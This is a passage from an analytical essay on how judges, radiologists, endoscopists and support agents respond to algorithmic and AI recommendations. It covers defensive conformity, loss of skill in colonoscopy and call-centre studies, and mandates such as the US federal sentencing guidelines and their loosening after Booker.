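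Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected, so blame is an inferred explanation. A judge on a short phone call might also follow a recommendation because it is the easy default or because it seems to be what the legislature wants. The evidence for blame is anecdotal. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, and a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal over a low bail that was out of line with the risk assessment. A sharper test would be whether the rise was larger among judges about to face an election.

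The study also measures average leniency, not variance between judges. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites earlier research in which Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges may therefore have felt less protected by the recommendation in some cases than in others.

### How jurors judge doctors who contradict an AI

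There is more direct evidence about blame in medicine. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. Some read about a missed brain bleed and others about a missed cancer. The table gives the share who sided with the patient's side, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

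| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it, and half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Contradicting a correct AI clearly hurt the radiologist. Agreeing with a mistaken one gave no significant protection compared with having no AI, unless jurors also heard how rarely the AI missed anything. So a radiologist has a strong reason not to dismiss something the AI flags, but much less reason to count on the AI for protection when it flags nothing. This fits the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model better than Albright's idea that agreement provides cover, though a recommendation written into law may well protect a judge more than software protects a doctor.

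A later experiment by the same group gave 282 participants the brain-bleed case. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's alarm. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand without the AI. This is close to the earlier experiment's 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI, so an independent first reading may remove most of the penalty. The effect of a first reading is unknown when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

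Jurors also care about what the AI recommends. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

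The AI in the story recommended either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy, and participants rated the reasonableness of the doctor's decision from 1 to 7. US participants rated the decision about 0.4 points higher on average when the dose matched the AI's recommendation (5.45 instead of 5.03 for the standard dose, and 5.16 instead of 4.74 for the unusual one). All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected a standard recommendation and gave the unusual dose. Rejecting an unusual recommendation in favour of standard care carried no clear penalty. Fear of a lawsuit should therefore make doctors reluctant to override an AI mainly when it recommends what most doctors would do anyway.

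People may place nearly as much of the blame on an AI adviser as on a human one. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers judged people who had followed selfish advice. Observers gave human advisers an average responsibility score of 37.8 and AI advisers 35.7, and did not punish people less for following a human than for following an AI.

All of these experiments use short written stories, and the malpractice stories all begin with a patient who has already been harmed. The experiments show that doctors have reason to fear contradicting an AI, but finding out whether they act on that fear requires evidence about their decisions.

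### Signs of defensive conformity in decisions

The most informative sign of defensive conformity is a change in decisions when the recommendation changes but the score doesn't, as in Kentucky. Researchers can look for this whenever an agency adds, removes or moves a recommendation without changing the underlying model. Albright cites research on US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release. But the agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so that study can't separate the two effects.

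Because the penalties are lopsided, a defensive decider should mostly override the tool in the direction that is safer for them. A defensive judge would often detain people the tool recommended releasing, but rarely release people it recommended detaining. New York City's judges fit this pattern, since they released far fewer people without conditions than the tool recommended. In the court that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges overrode recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release, so fear of contradicting the tool can't have been the main influence there. This test won't work for Kentucky, because its tool never recommended a harsh decision.

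One-sided overrides are only suggestive, because a judge who is stricter than the tool will also produce them. Decisions from before the tool arrived can help distinguish the two explanations, because a strict judge was already detaining these defendants, whereas a defensive judge released some of them until the tool advised against it. But the defensive-looking judge may have learned something from the tool, so it also helps to ask deciders what they privately believe. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. If radiologists without that trust still changed their reports to match the AI, fear would be a better explanation than belief.

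Another test is how judges react when a colleague releases someone against the tool's advice and that person commits a widely publicised crime. Judges who follow the tool to avoid blame should then override fewer recommendations to detain, but they have less reason to become stricter with defendants recommended for release. If they become stricter with everyone, general caution is enough to explain it. The weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study cut their overall release rates after violent crimes by other defendants, which could reflect either defensiveness or general caution.

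Finally, deciders who fear blame should override the AI more often when nobody can trace the disagreement to them. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, using 90 chest X-rays and a fake AI that was wrong on 12 of them. They told radiologists in one session that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted.

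For the eight healthy patients whom the AI wrongly flagged, radiologists ordered an unnecessary follow-up scan 51.4% of the time without the AI, 80.5% when they thought the AI's results would be deleted, and 86.0% when they thought the results would be kept on file. For the four cancers the AI missed, radiologists also missed them 26.7% of the time when they thought the results would be deleted and 33.0% when they thought the results would be kept, but this difference was not statistically significant.

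Most of the AI's influence therefore remained when disagreements would leave no record. The extra 5.5 points on false alarms are evidence of defensiveness, but they amount to only about two readings out of 40, because the analysis covered just five radiologists. The experiment may also understate the effect of fear in a hospital, since nobody could sue and, in every session, the radiologists believed that two researchers would compare their performance. A larger test might be possible in ordinary practice. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep AI findings permanently on stored images, so an analyst could compare their override rates with those of hospitals that delete the findings.

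### Ordinary conformity

People also go along with others when they have nothing to fear from a mistake. Psychologists distinguish between conforming to gain acceptance and conforming because they think the group probably knows better. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some heard a group of actors give answers that went against common moral views, and others heard what they believed was an AI do so. An AI that gave reasons swayed people almost as much as the human group did, and more than an AI that gave only brief answers. The participants did not risk losing a job or a lawsuit over their answers, so agreement with an AI is not in itself a sign of defensiveness.

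Blame depends on whether a bad outcome could be discovered, while ordinary conformity depends on what other people think or do. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) reports that going against the norm on AI use increases regret, with no significant difference between norms from colleagues and norms from superiors. If the regret came mainly from fear of punishment, a norm from superiors should have increased it more.

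In court data, the direction of convergence can help identify the motive. Judges who want to fit in should move towards their colleagues' usual decisions, and judges who want protection from blame should move towards the recommendation. Before the Kentucky law, judges gave lenient bail in 32% of cases, and the law then recommended it in 90% of cases. The judges moved away from their colleagues' old habits, so a wish to fit in can't explain the initial change, though it may have helped the new habit spread.

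Local habits can also keep people from using a tool. Pruss interviewed judges and officials in Pennsylvania, where a tool introduced in 2020 flagged some defendants about whom the judge might want more information before sentencing. Judges overwhelmingly ignored it, partly because each county already had its own custom about when to order a background report. The tool never recommended a sentence, so a judge who ignored it had little to fear if the sentence turned out badly.

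### When relief from blame improves decisions

Defensive conformity can be good for defendants if judges had been too cautious. Suppose the public regards a wrongful release and a wrongful detention as equally bad, which makes 50% the right risk threshold for detention. A judge who agrees but fears bad publicity might act as if a wrongful release were three times as bad, and detain anyone whose risk is above 25%. If a recommendation to release removes that fear, the judge's threshold returns to 50%, and a defendant with a 35% risk is released. If judges differ only in how much they fear publicity, they all end up with the same threshold when the recommendation is to release. The variance falls and decisions improve, even though the judges have learned nothing new about the defendants.

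McLaughlin and Spiess accept this exception to their result. When a decider already weighs mistakes differently from the public, pressure to follow the recommendation may improve decisions, though it still wastes some of what the decider knows. The pressure helps only if the recommendation is sound. Kentucky's legislature chose to recommend leniency for everyone below 14 points, whereas a cut-off of about 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The scores are compatible with either policy, so deciding whether the extra leniency was worthwhile requires data on what the released defendants did and a view about how bad each kind of mistake is.

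The defence is weaker for radiologists, because the mock jurors punished them for disagreeing with an AI that flagged a problem but gave them little credit for agreeing with one that found nothing. That pushes radiologists to order more follow-up scans, which Baird points out makes patients anxious and leaves everyone paying for the tests. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest designing the tool to make the cautious recommendation less often, or to give no recommendation when it is unsure, so that a doctor or judge has nothing to contradict.

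## Testing for lost skill

Deciders who anchor on a tool, or follow it out of fear, may still be able to decide well without it, unlike those who have lost skill. Lost skill is hard to see while the tool is running because the tool's advice makes up for much of the loss.

### Signs in ordinary records

Skills fade through lack of practice, which takes time. If the SD between judges in the invented court fell from 8 points to 4 within weeks of the score being introduced, lost skill can't be the reason. It could help explain only convergence that continued for months or years afterwards.

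In the earlier example, a judge with a typical error of 10 percentage points reduced it to 6.2 by giving the better tool the weight it warranted. If the judge's own error then grows to 15 points and the weight stays the same, the final error rises only to 7.6. A court that checked only decisions made with the tool would see less than a third of the judge's decline.

Overrides should become less useful before they become less common. The selective group in the earlier example overrode 120 wrong recommendations and 40 right ones, a net gain of 80 correct decisions. If these deciders lose skill without noticing, they may still override 160 recommendations, but with 80 wrong and 80 right, there is no net gain. The number of overrides will fall only if the deciders start to doubt themselves. A drop in usefulness is not conclusive evidence of lost skill, because a software update that fixes the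 tool's obvious mistakes can have the same effect by leaving only mistakes that are harder for anyone to spot.

### Ways to observe deciders without the tool

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give lost skill a precise definition. They define a "skilling effect":

skilling effect = results of deciders who always had the tool until now and have just lost it − results of deciders who never had it

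A negative number means lost skill. Both groups work without the tool on the same date, so a change in the caseload affects them equally. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a simple before-and-after comparison, which has no second group, can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, the mix of cases or long-term trends.

To estimate the effect, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign some deciders to have the tool throughout and others never to have it. The rest would start or stop using it on staggered dates. On each stopping date, an analyst would compare the people who have just lost the tool with those who have not yet had it. The design needs many people, because with 20 deciders and five dates, only one or two would stop on each date. Colleagues may also influence one another, in which case researchers would have to randomise whole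 hospitals or courthouses.

Many trials instead withhold the advice in randomly chosen cases. This shows how deciders perform without advice today, but because they have all used the tool on other cases, it doesn't show how they would have performed if the tool had never been introduced. Wang and Baiocchi conclude that such a trial can't measure the skilling effect without further assumptions about how past use changes behaviour. The trial can also overstate the tool's benefit. Suppose judges were right in 75% of cases before the tool was introduced, and are now right in 76% with it and 70% without it. The trial would show a gain of six percentage points, although the judges' accuracy with the tool is only one point higher than before it was introduced.

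Another option is to regularly give deciders test cases with known answers and no tool. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* combines this with a rollout to teams in random order, and suggests randomising extra training to see whether it prevents a decline. In a registered trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, junior and expert lawyers draft and criticise patent documents with and without AI, then do so again three months later. The graders don't know who had help from AI. But people who know they are being tested may try harder than usual, which would hide a decline caused by carelessness. And if the second set of cases is harder, it will look as though skill has been lost.

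Outages test deciders during normal work and without warning. But a system may crash because demand is unusually high, so the cases that arrive during an outage may be unusual too. If the outage is short, deciders can also put off the difficult cases until the tool comes back.

Comparing newcomers trained with and without the tool, as in the experiments with medical trainees described earlier, shows whether people acquire a skill but not whether experienced people lose one. The newcomers also have to take the test without the tool, because otherwise those who have learned nothing can do well by copying its answers.

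With any of these methods, reduced effort can look like lost skill. A doctor used to alerts may search less carefully on a day without them but still be able to search as well as ever. If performance recovers within a few days of the tool's removal, reduced effort is the more likely explanation.

### Colonoscopy in Poland, Japan and Norway

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

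The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% (of 795) to 22.4% (of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

Testing a tool by withholding it after adoption can make it look better than it is. In the same study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived. Afterward, they found them in 25.3% of patients with the AI and 22.4% without it, so the AI looks beneficial if the earlier rate is left out.

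The main objection is that other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. But some of the extra work replaced screening, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. A more serious possibility is that the waiting-list patients had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't account for.

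Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't tell whether doctors were hurrying. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also argues against a loss of skill on the grounds that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is roughly proportional to the fall in the detection rate. Advanced adenomas barely changed, but they were so rare that the data can't rule out a large fall.

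Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, suggest that doctors who can rely on alerts may practise spotting polyps less and pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They think this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails, and they recommend regular practice with the AI off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

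In a three-year Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) found no decline in detection without the detector. The centre they followed installed a detector in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. They analysed 4,712 matched patients. In the rooms without the detector, endoscopists who had started with detection rates of at least 25% improved, and the others did not change significantly. However, no group of doctors worked without the detector throughout, so ordinary improvement over the three years could have hidden some lost skill.

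In February 2026, Henry and East pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the Japanese doctors had found more large adenomas and more cancers in the rooms without the detector. They suggested that the AI distracts doctors from serious growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. *Reply to Henry and East*, from Okumura's group, answers that the numbers were small (16 cancers with the detector and 31 without) and that the patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. The reply also gives the cancer rate without the detector as 1.8%, which would mean about 42 cancers. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors probably didn't need an AI to see them.

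This dispute is about what doctors find while the detector is on. It isn't evidence of lost skill, because doctors found more of the serious growths without the detector. But if Henry and East are right, a hospital that tracks only the adenoma detection rate could miss a harmful change in what its doctors notice.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, took the tool away. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI detector, and found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of patients before, 31.5% during and 30.0% after. The change from before to after was not significant for either experienced or inexperienced doctors. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill, but this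 is less likely for the experienced ones.

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any harm may fade once the tool is removed. If so, inattention would explain the Polish result better than lost skill would. The Norwegian study used a different measure of detection, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### When a call centre's AI went down

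*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used outages of the AI to test for lost skill. It studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI that suggested replies during chats. Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36% and the most skilled fifth did not improve, so the spread in productivity fell.

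The AI sometimes stopped working for a few minutes or hours. In one case, an engineer's test crashed the system and nearly all chats went without suggestions. During outages, agents' chats were about 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the AI, whereas a loss of skill should have made them longer. Agents who had used the AI for only a month were barely faster during outages, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster.

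The chats during outages were probably unusual, and the estimates are noisy. Taken at face value, these figures would imply that agents did better without the AI, since chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than at baseline when it was working. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on whether agents solved the customer's problem in the outage chats, so the test covers only speed.

The comparison between agents is more convincing. Agents who had followed the AI's advice closely from the start were faster during outages, while those who had often ignored it were not. If ordinary experience explained the improvement, both groups should have become faster. The first group may have been more eager to learn, but the result is still evidence against a general loss of skill.

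The most skilled agents give more cause for concern. Like other agents, they followed more of the advice over time, even though they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers became slightly less satisfied. They may have been losing skill, or accepting adequate suggestions to save effort. To tell which, an analyst would need to know how well these agents solved problems during outages.

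Agents' results with the AI can't show whether they have lost skill, as the company's newcomers illustrate. Those who had the AI from their first day reached 2.5 resolutions per hour after two months, while those who never had it took eight to ten months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling this a learning curve because they can't tell whether the agents were learning or just following suggestions.

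### Experiments on performance after AI help

Randomised experiments avoid the problems of changing caseloads, but most are short. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people worked on fraction problems with or without an AI, then tried three more unaided. In the larger fraction experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, those who had used the AI got 71% of the final problems right, compared with 77% for those who hadn't. The gap in the first experiment was bigger, at 57% against 74%, but that experiment's rules for excluding participants may have exaggerated the difference.

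People do not forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes, but the AI group had less practice, and some of them may have stopped trying. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group, but the difference was not significant in the larger experiment. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, so they had little reason to persist. A hospital that switched off its AI for an afternoon might measure a similar drop in effort and mistake it for lost skill.

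How people use the AI seems to affect how well they do later. In the larger experiment, those who mostly asked it for answers later scored 65%, and those who asked for hints scored 76%. Participants chose how to use it, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that people who received feedback on how they were using an AI did about as well without it as people who had never had one.

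Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once the AI was gone, and predictions based on their results with the AI overestimated how well they would do alone. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), by contrast, some of the gains remained after researchers removed the AI, with no evidence of harm. The follow-up came immediately after the main task, so it can't show whether the gains would last.

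Evidence over longer periods is scarcer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper that used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. The working paper estimated that adopting AI raised their homework scores but lowered their scores in closed-book exams. The students were still learning the material, so the result applies more to trainees than to judges with decades of experience.

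### Why the spread in unaided performance can rise or fall

Even when an organisation measures unaided performance, the variance between deciders doesn't show whether they have lost skill. The table gives unaided results for 20 hypothetical endoscopists who see comparable patients. Before AI adoption, half of them find adenomas in 40% of patients and the other half in 24%.

| Unaided detection rates | Stronger half | Weaker half | Average | SD |
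|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 40% | 24% | 32% | 8 points |
| Only the stronger half lose skill | 30% | 24% | 27% | 3 points |
| Everyone loses the same amount | 35% | 19% | 27% | 8 points |
| Only the weaker half lose skill | 40% | 14% | 27% | 13 points |
| The weaker half gain skill | 40% | 34% | 37% | 3 points |

The average falls by five points in all three cases of lost skill, but the SD can fall, stay the same or rise. An SD of 3 can mean either that the best doctors have got worse or that the weakest have caught up.

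The Polish centres look most like the case in which the stronger half lose skill. Their unaided detection rates ranged from 21.7% to 39.7% before the AI was introduced and from 19.0% to 27.6% afterwards, and the two centres that had started highest fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the drift back towards normal after an unusually good period.

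In the Japanese study, the gap between stronger and weaker endoscopists may have widened without anyone getting worse. In the larger fraction experiment, unaided scores varied more among people who had used the AI, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points compared with 32, but part of that difference is due to their lower average.

In the Norwegian study, the SD between endoscopists' detection rates, after subtracting sampling error, was just under 9 points both before the AI was introduced and after it was removed. Yet one doctor's rate rose from 14% to 28% and another's fell from 22% to 12%. With so few patients per doctor, chance could explain much of those changes, but even if they were real, the stable SD would not have revealed them.

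## Testing for institutional mandates

Unlike fear of blame, which is informal, a mandate to agree with a tool is usually recorded in a dated document. The document proves that the rule existed, but the rule may not have caused the drop in variance, because judges might have been converging anyway or might have ignored the rule.

### The forms a mandate can take

Some mandates forbid certain decisions outright, while others only add work or scrutiny.

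| Form | What a decider must do to disagree | What to look for in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | Find a lawful exception | Decisions piled up at the edge of the permitted range |
| Written reasons | Explain each override | Fewer overrides in close cases, and stock phrases in the explanations |
| Supervisor approval | Persuade a superior | Drafts that change before they become final, and override rates that differ by supervisor |
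| Adherence target | Stay within a quota | Override rates just inside the quota |
| Software design | Click through ten screens instead of one | A change on the date of a software update |

Written reasons, approval and extra clicks all attach a cost to each override. Call this cost k, and measure it on the same scale as a, the harm of a wrongful release, and b, the harm of a wrongful detention. The judge's risk thresholds for detention become

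threshold when the tool recommends detention = (b − k) / (a + b)

threshold when the tool recommends release = (b + k) / (a + b)

If a and b are both 1 and k is 0.2, a judge whose threshold used to be 50% now overrides the tool only to release people whose risk is below 40% or to detain people whose risk is above 60%. The judge stops overriding the tool in close cases but still does so in cases they feel strongly about. Because k applies even to correct overrides, a judge for whom k is larger than b will follow a recommendation to detain someone they are certain is harmless.

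Extra work should discourage overrides most on busy days, but anchoring may also get worse then, since the pathologists described earlier gave an AI more weight under time pressure. A better test is to change the number of clicks an override takes in randomly chosen offices, without changing the score.

### Dates, limits and rebounds

Suppose the 20 judges in the invented court start using a score in January, and in September the chief judge orders written reasons for every override. If the SD between judges stays at 8 points until September and then falls to 4, the order is a much better explanation than the score. If the SD falls in January, the order can't be the reason, unless judges knew it was coming. If the score and the order start on the same day, the analyst needs data from other courts that adopted one without the other to separate their effects.

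A binding rule also produces a recognizable pattern in individual decisions. The table shows the prison terms, in months, that five invented judges would give the same offender. In one row, a rule allows only 24 to 30 months. In the other, every judge gives a weight of 0.68 to advice of 27 months.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | Judge E | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule or advice | 16 | 20 | 26 | 32 | 40 | 8.5 |
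| Binding range of 24–30 | 24 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 30 | 2.7 |
| Advice of 27, weight 0.68 | 23.5 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 28.6 | 31.2 | 2.7 |

The standard deviation is the same in both cases, but only the rule makes judges bunch at 24 and 30 months. Judges can also bunch because they favor round numbers. Anderson and colleagues noted that prison terms clustered at 6, 12 and 18 months even before the federal guidelines. A cluster at 24 months is therefore weak evidence of a rule unless it moves when the limit moves.

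Adherence targets can make deciders' averages more alike without making their decisions more alike. Suppose a health insurer's software predicts how many days each patient needs in a nursing home, and managers tell caseworkers to keep their average approved stay within 3% of the average prediction. If the average prediction is 20 days, caseworkers who used to average from 17 to 25 days will end up between 19.4 and 20.6. Each of them can still give one patient ten extra days by taking ten days from others. An analyst should find averages crowded near the two limits, and caseworkers who approved long stays early in the month should approve shorter ones later. Better accuracy can't explain that last pattern, because a patient's needs don't depend on what the caseworker approved for other people.

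The remaining test is to lift the rule but keep the tool. If the rule alone reduced the variation between judges, the SD should return to 8. If the SD stays at 4, the judges may have come to agree with the tool, anchored on it, lost skill or kept the habit of following it. Courts rarely run this experiment on purpose, but the US Supreme Court did something close to it in 2005.

### The sentencing guidelines of 1987

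The federal sentencing guidelines provide the fullest evidence of what a mandate does to differences between judges, although they involved no AI. A judge scored the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record, then used the two scores to find a range of prison terms in a grid of 258 boxes. The top of the range was only about 25% above the bottom. To go outside the range, a judge had to show that the case was atypical, or the prosecutor had to request a lower sentence for someone who had helped convict others.

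The difference between two typical judges fell from about 17% of the average sentence to about 11% once the guidelines took effect. The timing is imperfect evidence that the guidelines contributed to this drop. Anderson and colleagues found that the decline was concentrated in 1987–89, but they had too few cases per judge to date it more precisely. The guidelines covered only offences committed after 1 November 1987, and constitutional challenges delayed them until January 1989, so judges applied them in only about 48% of the cases filed in 1988–89.

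That percentage puts a rough limit on how much the guidelines could have reduced the difference by then. Among judges who served both before and after the change, the difference had already dropped from 18% to 8%. If the guidelines had removed every difference in the cases they covered and changed nothing in the rest, the overall difference would still have been about 9%. The guidelines can't have worked that well, since differences of 9% to 12% remained in later years, when they covered most cases. Either chance exaggerated the early fall or something else contributed to it.

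Anderson and colleagues suspect that the cause was instead the mandatory minimum sentences that Congress set for most drug offences in 1986, which applied to crimes committed from that autumn onward. The two mandates came into force about a year apart, and both reached the courts gradually as new offences came to trial.

The figures may also overstate how much changed for prisoners. Before 1987, a parole board decided when most of them were released, using a grid that resembled the later guidelines. The board may have already reduced some of the differences between judges. The 1984 law that led to the guidelines also abolished parole, so announced sentences could have converged more than time served did.

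### What happened when the rule became advisory

In *United States v. Booker* (January 2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. Judges still had to calculate and consider the range. In December 2007, the Court told appeal judges to defer more to sentences outside the range, and allowed trial judges to depart from the range because they disagreed with the policy behind it.

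Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to the judges who sentenced them and found that differences between judges had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. Yang's 2013 working paper of nearly the same title breaks the change down by period, using about 270,000 cases from courthouses that passed a test for random assignment of cases. The table gives the standard deviation between judges in the same courthouse for three outcomes.

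| Period | Status of the guidelines | Sentence length | Share sentenced below the range on the judge's initiative | Share given reductions at the prosecutor's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2000 – Apr 2003 | Binding | 2.6 months | 4.3 points | 3.7 points |
| May 2003 – Jan 2005 | Binding, with stricter appeals | 4.0 months | 3.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Jan 2005 – Nov 2007 | Advisory | 4.7 months | 5.9 points | 2.9 points |
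| Dec 2007 – Sept 2009 | Advisory, with more lenient appeals | 5.3 months | 7.4 points | 3.6 points |

Sentence length is weak evidence of a rebound. Its SD doubled from 2.6 to 5.3 months, but about half of the increase came before *Booker*, when the guidelines were still binding and Congress had just made appeals stricter. From the last period before the ruling, the SD rose by only about a third, and the margins of error overlap.

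The judges' own departures below the range fit the dates much better. The SD fell when appeals became stricter, rose when the guidelines became advisory and rose again when appeals became more lenient. The rule also controlled these departures most directly. Reductions at the prosecutor's request are a useful comparison because *Booker* gave prosecutors no new power to ask for them. The SD for these reductions hardly changed.

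The spread in judges' departure rates may have rebounded partly because judges went below the range more often after *Booker*. Differences in percentage points tend to widen as a rate moves away from zero. If the average rate had risen from 20% to 30%, for example, the SD would have grown by about a quarter even if no judge's threshold had moved relative to the others. The actual SD more than doubled between the second period and the last, so the higher rate is unlikely to explain the whole rebound.

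Yang's periods each last between about 20 months and three years, so other changes could also have affected the results. Research on racial gaps after *Booker* shows why this matters. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, reports that Black defendants received two months more in prison than white defendants after the ruling. The American Judges Association's *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (2013) describes a study that followed cases from arrest to sentencing and looked for a break at the time of the ruling. The study found a persistent racial gap but no evidence that the gap had grown. The researchers argued that earlier studies had failed to separate the ruling from surrounding trends. The same kind of test would be useful for differences between judges.

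According to a later report by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the increase in differences between judges slowed after 2011, but the differences generally persisted. In most of the cities the Commission analysed, sentences came to depend more on which judge heard the case. Law360 reports an exception in Oklahoma City, where differences between judges shrank after *Booker* and the average sentence became shorter. Judges who are free to ignore a rule may all ignore it in the same way, so if differences don't grow again once a rule becomes optional, that doesn't prove the rule never constrained anyone.

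### Judges who kept to the old rule

Lifting the rule affected some judges more than others. Yang's working paper describes the legal scholar Ryan Scott's earlier study of 2,262 cases and ten judges in Boston. Some of the judges sentenced below the guideline range about 16% of the time both before and after *Booker*, while others raised their rate to as much as 53%. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the gap between lenient and severe judges came to average more than two years in prison.

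Anchoring is an obvious possible explanation for why some judges kept sentencing as before, because every judge still has to calculate the guideline range before choosing a sentence. Bennett, a federal trial judge in Iowa who had sentenced more than 4,000 defendants, raised this concern in an article on anchoring. He was surprised that federal sentence lengths had mostly not changed since judges regained their discretion.

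Scott doubted that anchoring, inertia, fear of reversal or laziness explained why some judges stayed close to the guidelines. He proposed that they agreed with the guidelines, or chose to follow them because of their view of a court's proper role. The split among the Boston judges gives this some support. They had all worked under the same rule and all still had to calculate the guideline range, so habit and anchoring alone don't explain why some moved far from the guidelines and others stayed close. But people can differ in how easily they anchor, and a judge who is used to a rule may sincerely come to believe in it.

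Yang's results point more towards habit. In cases without a mandatory minimum, judges appointed after *Booker* were about 7 percentage points more likely than colleagues in the same courthouse to sentence below the guideline range on their own initiative. Across all cases, they were also 2.4 points more likely to sentence above it, which suggests that they were less attached to the guidelines, not just more lenient. However, the difference above the range almost vanished when Yang excluded cases with mandatory minimums.

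Yang interprets the gap as weaker anchoring among judges who had never sentenced under binding guidelines. "Habit" may be a better word than "anchoring", since both new and old judges had to start from the same calculated range, but the new judges hadn't spent years having to obey it. They may have differed in other ways too, though Yang checked that the pattern didn't simply reflect their appointment by George W. Bush.

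The two studies can be reconciled. Scott compared experienced judges with one another and had no turnover in his sample, so he couldn't test whether newcomers behaved differently. Having worked under a binding rule could lower departures on average, while personal agreement with the rule could determine which experienced judges depart most. Scott's sample is also small, and some of his statistical models weren't significant. His judges sat in Boston, where Yang found that differences grew more than in the average courthouse.

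Yang's finding suggests that a court that drops a mandate to follow an AI tool should compare judges who worked under the mandate with those who arrived afterwards, within the same building and period. If only the newcomers depart from the tool more often, the old rule may still be influencing decisions years after its repeal.

### Discretion that moves to other officials

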